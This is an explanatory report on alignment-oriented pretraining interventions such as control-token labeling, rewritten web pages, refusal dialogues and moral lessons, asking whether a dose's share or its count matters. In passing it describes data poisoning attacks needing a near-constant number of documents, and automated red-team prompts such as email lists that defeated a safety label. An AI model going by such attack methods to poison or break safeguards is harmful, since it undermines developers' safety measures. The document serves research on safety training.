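# How much data alignment-oriented pretraining experiments used, and whether share or count mattered

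## Ways to count the data in a pretraining intervention

A language model learns most of what it knows from a very large body of raw text, and developers then train it to act as an assistant. A pretraining intervention alters that text to change how the finished model behaves. Researchers have labeled documents as harmful or harmless, rewritten the harmful ones, inserted short moral comments, and added machine-written articles and stories in which AI systems behave well. They usually aim for alignment, meaning a model that acts on the values its developers intended, even when deceiving or harming people would serve some other goal.

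The experiments report the amount of intervention data in different units. One team gives a percentage of the corpus, another the number of documents, and another the number of tokens in a short final stage. The distinction matters because if the effect depends on the data's share of the corpus, a developer who trains on a hundred times more text needs a hundred times more intervention data. If it depends on the absolute amount, the same documents would be enough for a corpus of any size.

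### The stages of training

Developers measure text in tokens, the pieces that software cuts text into before a model processes it. A token can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. In English, a token averages about four characters or three-quarters of a word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*, so a billion tokens is roughly 750 million words. The same text can have different token counts for different models, which adds some error to comparisons between experiments.

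In pretraining, the model predicts each next token in the corpus, and an optimizer adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct token more probable. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but is not yet a good assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant using conversations, human preferences or rewards.

Most developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) notes that the term has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate phase that mixes specialized data with general pretraining text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds two other common features: a changed schedule for the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters) and a longer context window.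 Midtraining uses much less data than pretraining. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fully open Olmo 3 models were trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining and 100 billion in midtraining, followed by 50 or 100 billion to extend the context window. One percent of the data is therefore 1 billion tokens in midtraining but up to 59 billion in pretraining.

Continued pretraining means extra next-token training on raw text after the base model is finished. Usage of this term varies too, so the name of a stage is a poor guide to how much data was used. Liu and colleagues treat continued pretraining as the limiting case in which no general text remains in the mixture, while other teams mix old data with the new. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a single procedure as midtraining, as continued pretraining, and as mechanically equivalent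 to "synthetic document finetuning" (training on machine-written documents).

There are several arguments for shaping a model's behavior during pretraining instead of leaving it all to post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It therefore recommends including good AI role models in the training text. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that where safety training leaves gaps, a model falls back on expectations from pretraining, many of them probably learned from science fiction. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that text about misbehaving AI could be self-fulfilling. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues,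 2026) notes that pretraining covers far more kinds of situation than post-training does.

None of this settles the question, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Repeating pretraining also takes a lot of compute (about 20,000 GPU-hours for each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Alignment Pretraining*), so an intervention that worked only if applied from the first token would be slow to test and correct.

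### Count and share

Let S be the number of intervention tokens in training, D the number of tokens in the stage where they appear, and T the number of tokens in the whole run before post-training. Three measures follow:

- Absolute count: S
- Stage share: S/D
- Whole-run share: S/T

D and T include the intervention tokens. This hardly matters at a dose of 1%, but it does at high doses. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) combined 300 million intervention tokens with 300 million tokens of ordinary text. The stage share is therefore 50%, whereas dividing by the ordinary text alone would give 100%.

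Document share, the fraction of documents that the researchers changed, can be many times larger than token share. If a fraction d of documents receives an insertion averaging a tokens, and the average document is L tokens long, the insertions make up roughly d × a/L of the corpus. Minder and colleagues annotated about 10% of their documents with comments averaging 53 tokens, in a corpus whose documents average about 1,000. The formula gives 0.53%, close to their own figure of 0.55%. The annotated documents hold about 55 billion tokens, or 11% of the corpus, so counting them in full would give a figure twenty times larger. The smaller figure is the right one for comparison with other experiments, because the researchers added only the comments. The 10% shows how widely they scattered those comments. Labels are an extreme case, since adding one label token to every 1,000-token document gives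 a document share of 100% and a token share of 0.1%.

When intervention data is repeated, the count depends on whether repeats are included. Let U be the number of unique intervention tokens and e the number of passes over them. Then S = eU, and the stage share is eU/D. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) fixes the total budget for each model size, so a second pass over the domain data doubles both S and the share while U stays the same. Standard scaling laws, which predict a model's loss from its size and training budget, do not distinguish fresh tokens from repeated ones, as *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) points out. But the two are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues found that models predicted unseen mathematical text best after about five passes over the training set, and that code, Wikipedia and medical text reached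 their best point sooner. These results concern the prediction of text in a domain, and behavior may respond differently to repetition.

A token can also play two roles in training, which Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call the target role and the context role in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. As a target, token x_i contributes the loss −log p(x_i | x_<i), where x_<i is everything before it. As context, it is part of the prefix from which the model predicts every later token. Researchers can mask a token's loss, which removes that loss term but keeps the token as context for later ones. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) proposes doing this for dangerous passages, so that a model learns to respond sensibly to them without learning to write them.

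Context-only tokens, which the model reads but is not trained to predict, can still affect what it learns, so they need their own count alongside loss-carrying tokens. Yuan and colleagues replaced some training tokens with wrong but plausible words and found that removing the loss on those words did not reduce the damage. Minder and colleagues matched an early and a late version of their intervention exactly on loss-carrying tokens, but the late version passed about 55 billion tokens of documents through the model a second time as context.

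### One dose, three percentages

In a hypothetical run, a developer has 1 billion tokens of stories about well-behaved AI systems and plans 1,900 billion tokens of pretraining and 100 billion of midtraining. The developer can replace ordinary text with the stories in either stage, or add a short late stage of 2 billion tokens, half stories and half replayed text. The whole run is about 2,000 billion tokens in every case.

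| Where the stories go | Tokens in the stage | Stage share | Whole-run share | Story tokens in each batch of 4 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout pretraining | 1,900 billion | 0.053% | 0.05% | about 2,100 |
| Throughout midtraining | 100 billion | 1% | 0.05% | 40,000 |
| Short late stage | 2 billion | 50% | 0.05% | 2,000,000 |

The data is the same in every row, but a summary could accurately give the dose as 50%, 1% or 0.05%. The last column shows what the stage share means in practice. A model trains on batches of text and updates its parameters once after each batch. In the late stage, stories make up half the text in every batch. Spread through pretraining, the same stories would make up about two documents in a batch of 4,000, at 1,000 tokens per document.

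Real experiments have the same ambiguity. Tice and colleagues used 500 million synthetic tokens, which made up half of a 1-billion-token stage of continued pretraining, or about 1% of a 50-billion-token midtraining stage. Either way, they were roughly 0.09% of the whole run.

### Why a fixed corpus cannot settle the question

The natural way to study dose is to train several models on corpora of the same size, each with more intervention data than the last. Such a study can show that more data works better and where the gains level off, but not whether share or count is responsible. When the corpus size D is constant, share and count change in proportion, so their effects can't be separated.

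Suppose a team finds that 1 billion tokens in a 100-billion-token corpus are enough to make a model behave well. A developer with a 10-trillion-token corpus would need 1 billion tokens if the count matters, but 100 billion if the share matters. The experiment fits both readings equally well, and testing more doses at the same corpus size would not show which is right.

What does help is to change the size of the corpus, first holding the count fixed and then holding the share fixed:

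| Run | Corpus | Intervention tokens | Share | If count governs | If share governs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 billion | 1 billion | 1% | – | – |
| Same count | 1,000 billion | 1 billion | 0.1% | Same effect | Weaker effect |
| Same share | 1,000 billion | 10 billion | 1% | Stronger effect | Same effect |

Each corpus size also needs a control model with no intervention data, because longer training can change behavior on its own.

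Running only the second row could mislead because of saturation. If the starting dose was already more than enough, cutting the share tenfold might leave the effect intact, and count would seem to determine the effect even though the dose was too high to tell. Running the third row as well guards against this. If the effect stays the same in both enlarged runs, the experiment hasn't shown whether share or count matters, and the team should start again from a smaller dose.

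The effect could also depend on something between count and share, such as S/D^β, where β = 0 is pure count and β = 1 is pure share. A corpus ten times larger would then need 10^β times as much intervention data for the same effect, or about three times as much at β = 0.5.

Both halves of the design have precedents outside alignment. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) kept the number of malicious documents fixed as the corpus grew, whereas earlier work on such attacks had assumed a fixed percentage. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) kept the share of invented biographies constant while they lengthened training.

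### Three confounders

Even this design can give misleading results if something else changes along with the corpus, most likely the data's placement in training, the model size or the number of unique documents.

Placement is the easiest to overlook. In the invented run, the stage share differs almost a thousandfold between the first row and the last, but comparing the resulting models would not isolate the effect of share, because the stories also move from the beginning of the run to its end. Data that comes last may have a disproportionate influence. *Alignment midtraining for animals* suggests this of its own method, and Tice and colleagues saw the largest changes in their base models when they inserted documents late. But later is not always better. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), the safest base models under ordinary sampling came from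 interventions that began 20% or 60% of the way through, while under a different method of generating text the earliest start did best. Placement can also interact with share. In experiments with computer code, Liu and colleagues found that a model could absorb a high proportion of specialized data early in training but needed a lower proportion late.

Model size usually grows together with the corpus. Chinchilla-optimal training, a common rule of thumb, uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so a fixed set of documents becomes a smaller share of the corpus as models get bigger. Larger models can also learn from fewer examples, and the two effects might cancel, making share look irrelevant when it isn't. Varying the corpus while keeping model size fixed avoids this problem. Souly and colleagues did so by also training their two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text.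 Gu and colleagues found that the share needed before a model memorized more than a little depended on the model's size. Trends can even reverse depending on what is held constant. Li and colleagues found that larger models did best with fewer repetitions when the corpus stayed the same size, but with more when it grew in proportion to the model.

The number of unique documents can change while count and share stay fixed. A billion tokens could be a million documents of 1,000 tokens, each used once, or 10,000 such documents, each used a hundred times. The same-share run in the design needs ten times as many intervention tokens. A team can write new documents, which increases variety along with the count, or repeat the old ones and risk that the model memorizes their wording. Even a large set of new documents may have limited variety. Tice and colleagues generated millions of distinct documents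 showing aligned behavior, but these covered only 2,671 scenarios, with an average of about 2,800 documents each.

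## Conditional pretraining with labels on the whole corpus

A developer can change a pretraining corpus by labeling its text, without removing or rewriting any of it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) labeled the sentences in 99% of a corpus as good or bad, trained a model on the whole corpus, and then gave the model the "good" label when it generated text. If dose is measured as the share of the corpus labeled, this is close to the maximum.

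### How conditional training works

The method has four steps:

1. A scoring program gives each segment of a document (a sentence, or a line of code) a reward, which is higher for more acceptable text.
2. A threshold t sorts the segments. If the reward is at least t, the researchers put a "good" control token in front of the segment. Otherwise they put a "bad" one.
3. The model trains on the whole labeled corpus by ordinary next-token prediction. The control tokens carry loss like any other token, so the model also learns to predict which label comes next.
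4. To generate text, the researchers start the model off with a "good" token and set the probability of the "bad" token to zero.

Earlier researchers had usually put one label on a whole document. Korbak and colleagues found that labeling each segment worked substantially better.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why a label should help at all, using a corpus that mixes Wikipedia with Reddit. With good and bad text in place of their two sources, the formula is:

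p(next | context) = p(next | context, good) × p(good | context) + p(next | context, bad) × p(bad | context)

An ordinary model implicitly weights its predictions by how likely the context is to come from the good or bad part of the corpus. A rude opening makes the bad part more likely, so the model continues rudely. Fixing the label at "good" leaves only p(next | context, good), so the model still uses the context to predict the next token but no longer to infer which kind of text it is in. The bad text stays in the corpus, so the model can still learn vocabulary, facts and grammar from it.

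Korbak and colleagues tried conditional pretraining on three tasks. For each task, they trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture (124 million parameters) on 3.32 billion tokens, which is roughly compute-optimal for that size.

| Task | Training text | Scoring program | Condition for a "good" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.95 million documents from the Pile, a public text collection | Detoxify, a classifier of toxic comments | Toxicity probability of at most 0.00056 |
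| Personal information | 1.95 million documents from the Pile | Scrubadub, a detector of personal data | No detected item in the sentence |
| Code style | 1.5 million Python files from GitHub | pycodestyle, a checker for Python's PEP 8 style guide | No violation on the line |

The paper lists the toxicity threshold as a positive number, but the reward is the negative of the toxicity probability and can never be above zero, so the threshold must refer to the probability itself.

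Korbak and colleagues do not report what percentage of segments were labeled good or bad, but the thresholds show that the "bad" label covered a good deal of ordinary prose. A sentence that Detoxify scored as 99.9% likely to be harmless would still be labeled "bad". In the personal information task, the detector also flagged names of people, places and organizations, so a sentence that merely mentioned Paris would probably count as bad.

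### Ninety-nine percent of the text, a few percent of the tokens

The researchers left a random 1% of sentences unlabeled. They measured general ability partly by how closely a model's output distribution matched that of GPT-3, a much larger model. GPT-3's text contains no labels, and they suspected that it was out of distribution for a model trained only on labeled sentences. Leaving some sentences unlabeled improved the match slightly, with a negligible loss of alignment.

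The dose depends on what counts as intervention data. Including the text that the labels describe, it is about 3.3 billion tokens, or 99% of the run, which has only one stage. At an average of 25 tokens per sentence, the corpus would hold about 130 million sentences and as many labels, so the added labels alone would make up 4% of the tokens. Lines of code are shorter, and at 10 tokens per line the labels would make up 9%.

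The added tokens are also unusually repetitive, since there are only two distinct ones. The model has to learn how the text after "good" differs from the text after "bad", and it learns that from the labeled sentences themselves. The larger figure is therefore more informative for this method. Inserted comments are different because they add new content.

### Comparison with filtering and other objectives

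To measure misalignment, Korbak and colleagues generated 4,096 samples from each model, scored them with the same program that had produced the labels, and averaged the scores. This is a weak point in the design, because a model that had learned the scorer's quirks would look better aligned than it was. Conditional training still reduced the toxicity score by 92%, from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011.

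They tested four other ways of using the same scores:

- **Filtering** drops documents whose average reward is too low and repeats the remaining ones until the model has seen 3.32 billion tokens.
- **Unlikelihood training** lowers the probability of the tokens in bad segments.
- **Reward-weighted regression** gives segments with higher rewards more weight in the loss.
- **Advantage-weighted regression** does the same after subtracting the reward that the model itself predicts.

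On each of the three tasks, no other method beat conditional training on both alignment and closeness to GPT-3, and it was the only method with this result. Filtering came close and beat it on code style, but lost more general ability than any other method on the personal information and code tasks. The two regression methods barely improved on ordinary pretraining, and unlikelihood training worked well only for toxicity.

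The labels had little effect on performance on language tasks. After further training on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the toxicity model averaged 71.4 with conditional training and 72.1 with ordinary pretraining. The personal-information model averaged 72.5 with conditional training and 72.1 with ordinary pretraining. But on a test of writing working programs, conditional training did worse than ordinary pretraining and no better than filtering. Samples from the conditional models were also less varied.

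The researchers then had another language model, InstructGPT, search for prompts that would provoke bad output. Over ten rounds, the conditional models had much lower average scores for toxicity and personal information than the ordinary models, by up to a factor of ten, but their scores kept rising with no sign of leveling off. For toxicity, the most damaging prompt in the paper's examples scored 0.96 against the ordinary model and 0.16 against the conditional one. For personal information, the conditional model did worse, at 0.058 against 0.036. The prompts that worked on it were lists of email addresses, which it continued despite the "good" label.

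### The threshold

Korbak and colleagues also trained models with different values of t for both conditional training and filtering. They plotted the results but did not tabulate them. For the main runs, they chose the setting with the best combination of misalignment score and closeness to GPT-3.

Raising the threshold changes some "good" labels to "bad", so the model trains on fewer good segments, but the labeled share stays at 99%. The experiment therefore tests how strict the label should be, with the amount of labeling held constant. Even if only the good segments counted as the dose, their number and share would fall together, because the corpus was always 3.32 billion tokens. A stricter threshold also changes what "good" means, so if the model behaved better at a high threshold, the cause could be cleaner examples rather than their number.

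### Starting the labels late

The runs that began late say more about dose. Korbak and colleagues took models that had been through ordinary pretraining for 50% or 90% of the corpus and switched them to training with feedback for the rest, about 1.66 billion or 300 million tokens. They kept the same documents in the same order, so every model saw 3.32 billion tokens in total. For personal information, the misalignment score is the number of detected items per character, which the last column converts to items per 1,000 characters:

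| Start of labeling | Labeled tokens | Stage share | Whole-run share | Detected items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the first token | about 3.3 billion | 99% | 99% | 1.3 |
| After 50% of training | about 1.6 billion | 99% | 50% | 1.8 |
| After 90% of training | about 0.3 billion | 99% | 10% | 2.3 |

(The paper gives the length of the last run as 3.3 billion tokens at this point, evidently a slip for 330 million.)

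The late-labeled models were also easier to attack. On personal information, the fully labeled model took ten rounds of attack to reach the score that a late-labeled model reached after one.

Stage share was the same in all three runs but the results differed, so stage share alone cannot determine the effect. The table does not separate the other explanations, because labeled count and whole-run share fall together when the total is fixed, and the starting point changes too. Korbak and colleagues conclude that alignment is closely tied to how much feedback a model receives. They also suggest that never learning a bad habit is better than learning and then unlearning it, which is a claim about timing that the same three numbers also support.

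Some of the gap may come from the switch itself. The late runs had to add two new tokens to the model's existing vocabulary, and both alignment and ability dropped noticeably for the next 100 million tokens, about a third of the shorter run. The researchers also restarted the learning-rate schedule, and in the 1.66-billion-token runs for personal information they used a learning rate one-fifth as high as in pretraining. But the new tokens can't explain the whole gap. The researchers tried all five feedback methods late, four of which need no new tokens, and on toxicity and personal information even the best of them fell well short of conditional training from the start.

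These runs also do not show how pretraining labels compare with modern post-training. The late stages used supervised methods on ordinary documents. The team tried reinforcement learning too, but left it out because it was not competitive with the supervised methods. Both late stages were also very long by the standards of the time, when supervised training after pretraining typically took less than 2% of the budget.

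To separate the effect of count from the effect of share, the team would have had to keep the last 330 million labeled tokens fixed and vary the length of the ordinary pretraining before them.

The paper also tests whether the timing of labels matters, but it shows the result only as a plotted curve, without numbers or discussion. For toxicity, the researchers trained a model with labels for the first 1.6 billion tokens and without them afterwards. It had the same amount of labeled data, and the same labeled share of the whole run, as the model that got its labels in the second half. Minder and colleagues later matched their early and late versions in this way, and added another in which the model saw every comment twice, once in pretraining and again in midtraining.

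### Labels on part of the corpus

If labels teach a model the difference between two kinds of text, labeling far less of the corpus might be enough. Google added toxicity control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2, a large language model from 2023, and Korbak and colleagues describe the results as good. *Dolma* (2024), a paper on an open pretraining corpus that also reviews other developers' disclosures about their data, notes that Google identified toxic text with Perspective API, a public toxicity classifier. The paper found too little detail about the control tokens to reproduce the method. Google also didn't disclose the size of the corpus, so it is hard to say how much data it labeled.

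At about the same time, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues at NVIDIA published a partial-labeling experiment in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023). They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens, scored each one for toxicity with Perspective API, and put a short sentence such as "This is a non-toxic post." in front of some of them. In their best version, they labeled 90% of the clearly toxic samples (3.7% of the corpus) and 90% of the clearly harmless ones (31%), and left the other 65% unchanged. At roughly a dozen tokens per label, the added text comes to about 0.2% of the corpus.

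They measured how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic. With the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, this rate was 61% lower for models trained with labels than for ordinary ones, averaged over four models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. For a model of 8.3 billion parameters, it was nearly 70% lower. So labeling about a third of the corpus was enough for a large effect, in models up to 67 times the size of those Korbak and colleagues used.

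Most of that effect depended on using the label at generation time. Without it, the reduction was 54 percentage points smaller, at only about 7%. Training on labeled text let the developers control the model's behavior with the label, but hardly changed its default behavior. This matters for comparisons with other interventions, since stories about well-behaved AI systems are meant to change that default.

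Filtering worked well in the earlier experiment but reduced the toxic rate by only 17% here. The NVIDIA team removed only the most toxic 4% of samples and replaced them with harmless ones. In the earlier experiment, Korbak and colleagues dropped every document with an average toxicity probability above 0.00078. Their rule looks far stricter, though the two classifiers are not directly comparable.

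Prabhumoye and colleagues also varied the share of samples that carried the harmless label, testing 3.8%, 17% and 31% while keeping the toxic labels fixed. The average improvement over eleven tasks, which included ability tests as well as toxicity, rose with each increase. A version that used a numerical score ("toxicity: 0.1") as the label did best at 17%. Because the corpus stayed the same size, the count and share of labelled samples rose together, so these runs cannot show which was responsible.

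Another comparison in the same paper bears more directly on whether share or count mattered, although the team did not design it for that purpose. They trained each model size on 96 million samples and again on 150 million (roughly 190 and 300 billion tokens) with the same labeling rates, so the share stayed constant while the number of labels grew by 56%. The two models trained on more data reduced toxicity by 60% and 64%. The average reduction across all four models was 61%, so the two trained on less data must also have averaged about 61%. More labels at the same share therefore made almost no difference.

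That is consistent with share determining the effect, but also with saturation, since the smaller dose already had about 33 million labeled samples. The 56% increase was also modest, and no run kept the number of labels fixed while the corpus grew. The result is weak evidence against a strong effect of count at this dose, and it doesn't show what would happen with a thousandth as many labels.

### Later use and tests

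Google has continued to list conditional pretraining among its safety measures, first in its report on the Gemini 2.5 models, alongside data filtering and post-training, and again in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). Neither document gives the share of data with labels or reports the labels' effect separately, so they show that Google considers the method worth using, but not how much it contributes. Other researchers have combined labels with further changes to the text. The Safety Pretraining project, for example, used a harmfulness tag along with filtering and rewriting.

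The most direct successor, by Castillo and colleagues, replaced the two labels with 844. They argue that a developer who picks one distinction before pretraining, such as toxic or harmless, has to pretrain again from scratch to control anything else. They took their labels from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Each segment of about 256 tokens in the training data is labeled with some features present in the upcoming text and some absent from it.

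The labels were also moved out of the text. A separate part of the network reads them and passes the result to the part that generates text, and no information flows back. With ordinary control tokens, labels and text share one input, so someone who controls the prompt can try to override the label. The email lists that defeated the earlier model are a simple example.

The 3-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, with 54 billion unique tokens repeated more than nine times. The researchers steered it toward various concepts and let an automated attacker add text to the prompt to cancel the steering. The model kept 92% of its original score for expressing the concept. Two stronger models of similar size, steered by a plain instruction in the prompt, kept 26% and 19%, while a smaller model the team had trained to follow such instructions kept 85%. In a more controlled comparison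 at 400 million parameters, with the same data and training recipe, the model with the separate channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 on a two-point scale after various attacks, while the ordinary design scored at most 0.83.

Labeling at this level of detail takes a lot of compute. Korbak and colleagues expected scoring a corpus to take little compute compared with pretraining, because a small classifier can do it. Castillo and colleagues used 5 to 10% of their compute on labels, and the share was that low only because they reused the same text so many times. They estimate that labeling a corpus for a single pass would take about half as much compute as the pretraining itself. It would therefore be useful to know how much of the corpus needs labels, but their experiment does not address this, since every model with the control channel trained on a fully labeled corpus, and they did not rerun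 the original two-label method for comparison.

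## Safety Pretraining with rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons

Conditional pretraining labels harmful text without changing it. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) also used a label, but they changed the text too. Language models rewrote mildly harmful web pages as lessons for schoolchildren and turned the worst pages into refusals and moral essays. The researchers then trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on the result. According to *SafeLM-1.7B*, the description of the released model by their research group, locuslab, training used 600 billion tokens, about 180 times as many as Korbak and colleagues used.

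The safety gains were large, but it is hard to say how much of each kind of data produced them. The team gave a token count for only one component, and the label was the only one whose amount they varied separately.

### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

The method starts with a safety score for every page, which decides what happens to it. A page gets the highest score that any of its content earns:

| Score | Typical content | What the team made from it |
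|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsafe | Kept as it was |
| 1 | Mild profanity, a mention of alcohol | Rewritten page |
| 2 | Minor insults, a passing mention of politics or religion, mild financial or medical advice without a disclaimer | Rewritten page |
| 3 | Stereotypes, moderate violence, a brief mention of weapons or self-harm | Rewritten page |
| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, detailed references to illegal acts | Refusal dialogue and moral lesson |
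| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts | Refusal dialogue and moral lesson |

GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, scored a sample of pages from FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Scoring a whole corpus that way would be expensive, so the team used two cheaper scorers. One was Qwen 2.5, a 7-billion-parameter language model given the same rubric, and the other was a much smaller classifier that the team trained on the sample. Each page received the higher of the two scores.

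Taking the higher score catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text. Of the held-out pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or above, the combined scorer caught 95%. A profanity checker of the kind that developers often use to filter pretraining data caught 3%, and Llama Guard, a model built to detect unsafe content, caught 10%. On the other hand, the combined scorer often gave a higher score to pages that deserved a 0. Since the rubric already counts a mild swear word as unsafe, much of the "harmful" text in this experiment was probably ordinary web writing. (Minder and colleagues later reused the classifier.)

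### Lessons, refusals and essays

The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model rewrote the pages. For each page, software picked one of twelve prompts at random, each specifying a format such as a podcast, a textbook chapter, a TED talk or a conversation between a parent and a child. The prompts also required the model to keep the page's ideas, explain why any sensitive idea is sensitive, and make every sentence safe to read on its own. One original is a web page for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and consists largely of image credits and comment buttons. In the rewrite, a child asks about the picture and a parent explains what lynchings were and how they relate to racism.

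The published prompts all address children, usually of middle-school age. Besides treating harm differently, the rewrites are therefore more explanatory and more uniform in tone than the originals, and either difference could affect the finished model.

To build a dataset called RefuseWeb, the team had a model write dialogues based on pages with a score of 4 or 5. In each dialogue, a user makes a harmful request inspired by the page, and the assistant politely declines, explains what is wrong with the request and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The team often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or roles such as student and teacher, so that the refusals would not all look like chatbot transcripts.

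Llama 3.1 produced the moral lessons by rewriting the refusal dialogues as short third-person articles in the style of an educational website or an ethics blog. One harmful page can therefore lead to both a refusal and an essay on why the request was wrong in the corpus.

### The harmfulness tag and SafeBeam

The last component reintroduces unsafe text in its original wording, marked with a control token meaning "potentially unsafe content". Safety Pretraining inserts this token only in unsafe text, at random positions, amounting to 5% of the text's length. A training sequence of 2,048 tokens would contain about 100 copies of it.

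The model learns to predict the tag like any other token, so the probability it gives to the tag works as a running estimate of whether the text is harmful. A model that could tell the two kinds of text apart perfectly would put this probability near 5% throughout unsafe text and near zero elsewhere. The team's generation method, SafeBeam, uses the estimate to choose between possible answers. It is a version of beam search, which develops several candidate answers in parallel, and repeats four steps for each new token:

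1. Extend each of the k partial answers with several likely next tokens.
2. For every extended answer, calculate the probability that the tag would come next.
3. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest tag probability.
4. From the rest, keep the k candidates that the model considers most probable overall.

SafeBeam has no fixed threshold for harm. It always discards half of the model's candidate continuations and keeps the safer ones, so a harmful continuation survives if all the candidates are harmful.

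### How much of each component the model saw

The paper does not disclose what share of the 600 billion training tokens came from each component. It gives a token count only for the rewritten pages, of which the team generated over 100 billion tokens. locuslab's *Artifacts released with Safety Pretraining*, a listing of the published datasets and models, adds the number of entries in each dataset. That allows rough estimates, assuming that the model saw every entry once:

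| Component | Published size | Estimated share of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten pages | Over 100 billion tokens; 14.8 million entries | 17% from the token count; 2.5% from the entries, at 1,000 tokens each |
| Refusal dialogues | 1.65 million entries | 0.14%, at 500 tokens each |
| Moral lessons | 2.81 million entries | 0.23%, at 500 tokens each |
| Harmfulness tags | 5% of the length of tagged text | Unknown, because the amount of tagged text is not disclosed |
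| Unaltered safe text, including code and math | Not disclosed | Unknown |

The entry lengths are assumptions, and the model may have seen some entries several times or not at all. Even the figure for the rewritten pages is uncertain, because 100 billion tokens over 14.8 million entries is about 6,800 tokens per entry, which is very long for a rewritten web page. The public dataset may be only part of what the team generated, or each entry may hold several rewrites. The paper also briefly mentions a synthetic dataset of 300 billion tokens, which would be half the run. The share of rewritten text could be anywhere from a few percent to about half.

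The estimates for the refusals and moral lessons are also rough, but they suggest a much smaller amount of data. If entries average 500 tokens, the two datasets together hold about 2.2 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the training run. The model would have had to train on each entry about 13 times for them to make up even 5%.

The tags' share of tokens depends on how much text the team considered unsafe enough to tag. If a tenth of the corpus was tagged, the tags would make up about 0.5% of the total.

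### Adding the components one at a time

Maini and colleagues trained a series of models to measure what each kind of data contributed. The first was trained on unfiltered text, the second on only the pages that scored 0, and each later model added one more kind of data. All the models then went through the same post-training, on ordinary conversations and examples of refusing harmful requests. Finally, the team fine-tuned them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

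Fine-tuning on harmless data such as these math problems often weakens a model's refusals, so the tests measure how well safe behavior survives later training. Before fine-tuning, all the models almost always refused harmful requests. Fine-tuning nearly quadrupled the ordinary model's attack success rate, to 38.8%. This rate is the share of harmful requests, taken from four standard test sets, that draw an answer a separate model judges to be harmful.

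| Training text | Attack success rate | Average on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Pages with score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| + rewritten pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| + refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not reported |
| + moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Removing the unsafe pages made the model slightly less safe. The researchers' explanation is that a model doesn't learn how to respond to harmful content it has never seen. Korbak and colleagues, by contrast, found that filtering reduced toxicity, but the two experiments measured different things. A model can avoid writing toxic text unprompted and still fail to recognize a request it should refuse.

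Each later component lowered the rate. The moral lessons lowered it least, by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten pages, although the paper credits the lessons with the largest gain. Their proportional effect was also the smallest. This doesn't show that they are the least useful component, because the team added the components in only one order. The lessons and refusals teach much of the same material, so whichever came second would probably have had less left to improve.

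None of these steps isolates the effect of quantity, because each one increases the total amount of intervention data by adding a new kind. To test quantity, the team would have had to train one model with, say, half of the refusals and another with all of them. The published checkpoints locuslab lists are all labeled as 600-billion-token runs, so the new data presumably also replaced other data.

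The results hint that the kind of data matters more than its volume. The refusals and moral lessons together lowered the rate by 13.6 points, more than the rewritten pages did, probably with far fewer tokens. They also resemble the test much more closely, since in the test a user makes a harmful request and the model should decline.

The tag lowered the rate further, to 8.4%, the paper's headline result. This step also combines several changes. The team added tagged harmful text to pretraining, tagged some of the harmful examples in post-training, and evidently used SafeBeam to generate the answers.

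The researchers also tried adding the tag only in post-training, after ordinary pretraining, and got an attack success rate of about 30%. They conclude that the tag has to be part of pretraining for its effect to last. But the model with the early tag had apparently also trained on the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons, which brought the rate down to 20% without the tag. It would have been fairer to add the tag in post-training to the model pretrained on that data without it.

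### How many tags to insert

The tag density test is the only one in the paper that changes the amount of a single component. Maini and colleagues inserted tags at 3%, 5% and 10% of the length of the unsafe text, or roughly 60, 100 and 200 tags in a training sequence of 2,048 tokens. They kept the rewritten pages, refusals and moral lessons in all three runs.

The 5% setting had the lowest attack success rate. The paper doesn't give the rates for the three settings, so the size of the advantage is unknown, and it doesn't report their over-refusal results. It also mentions no repeated training runs, and a small difference between single runs could be due to chance.

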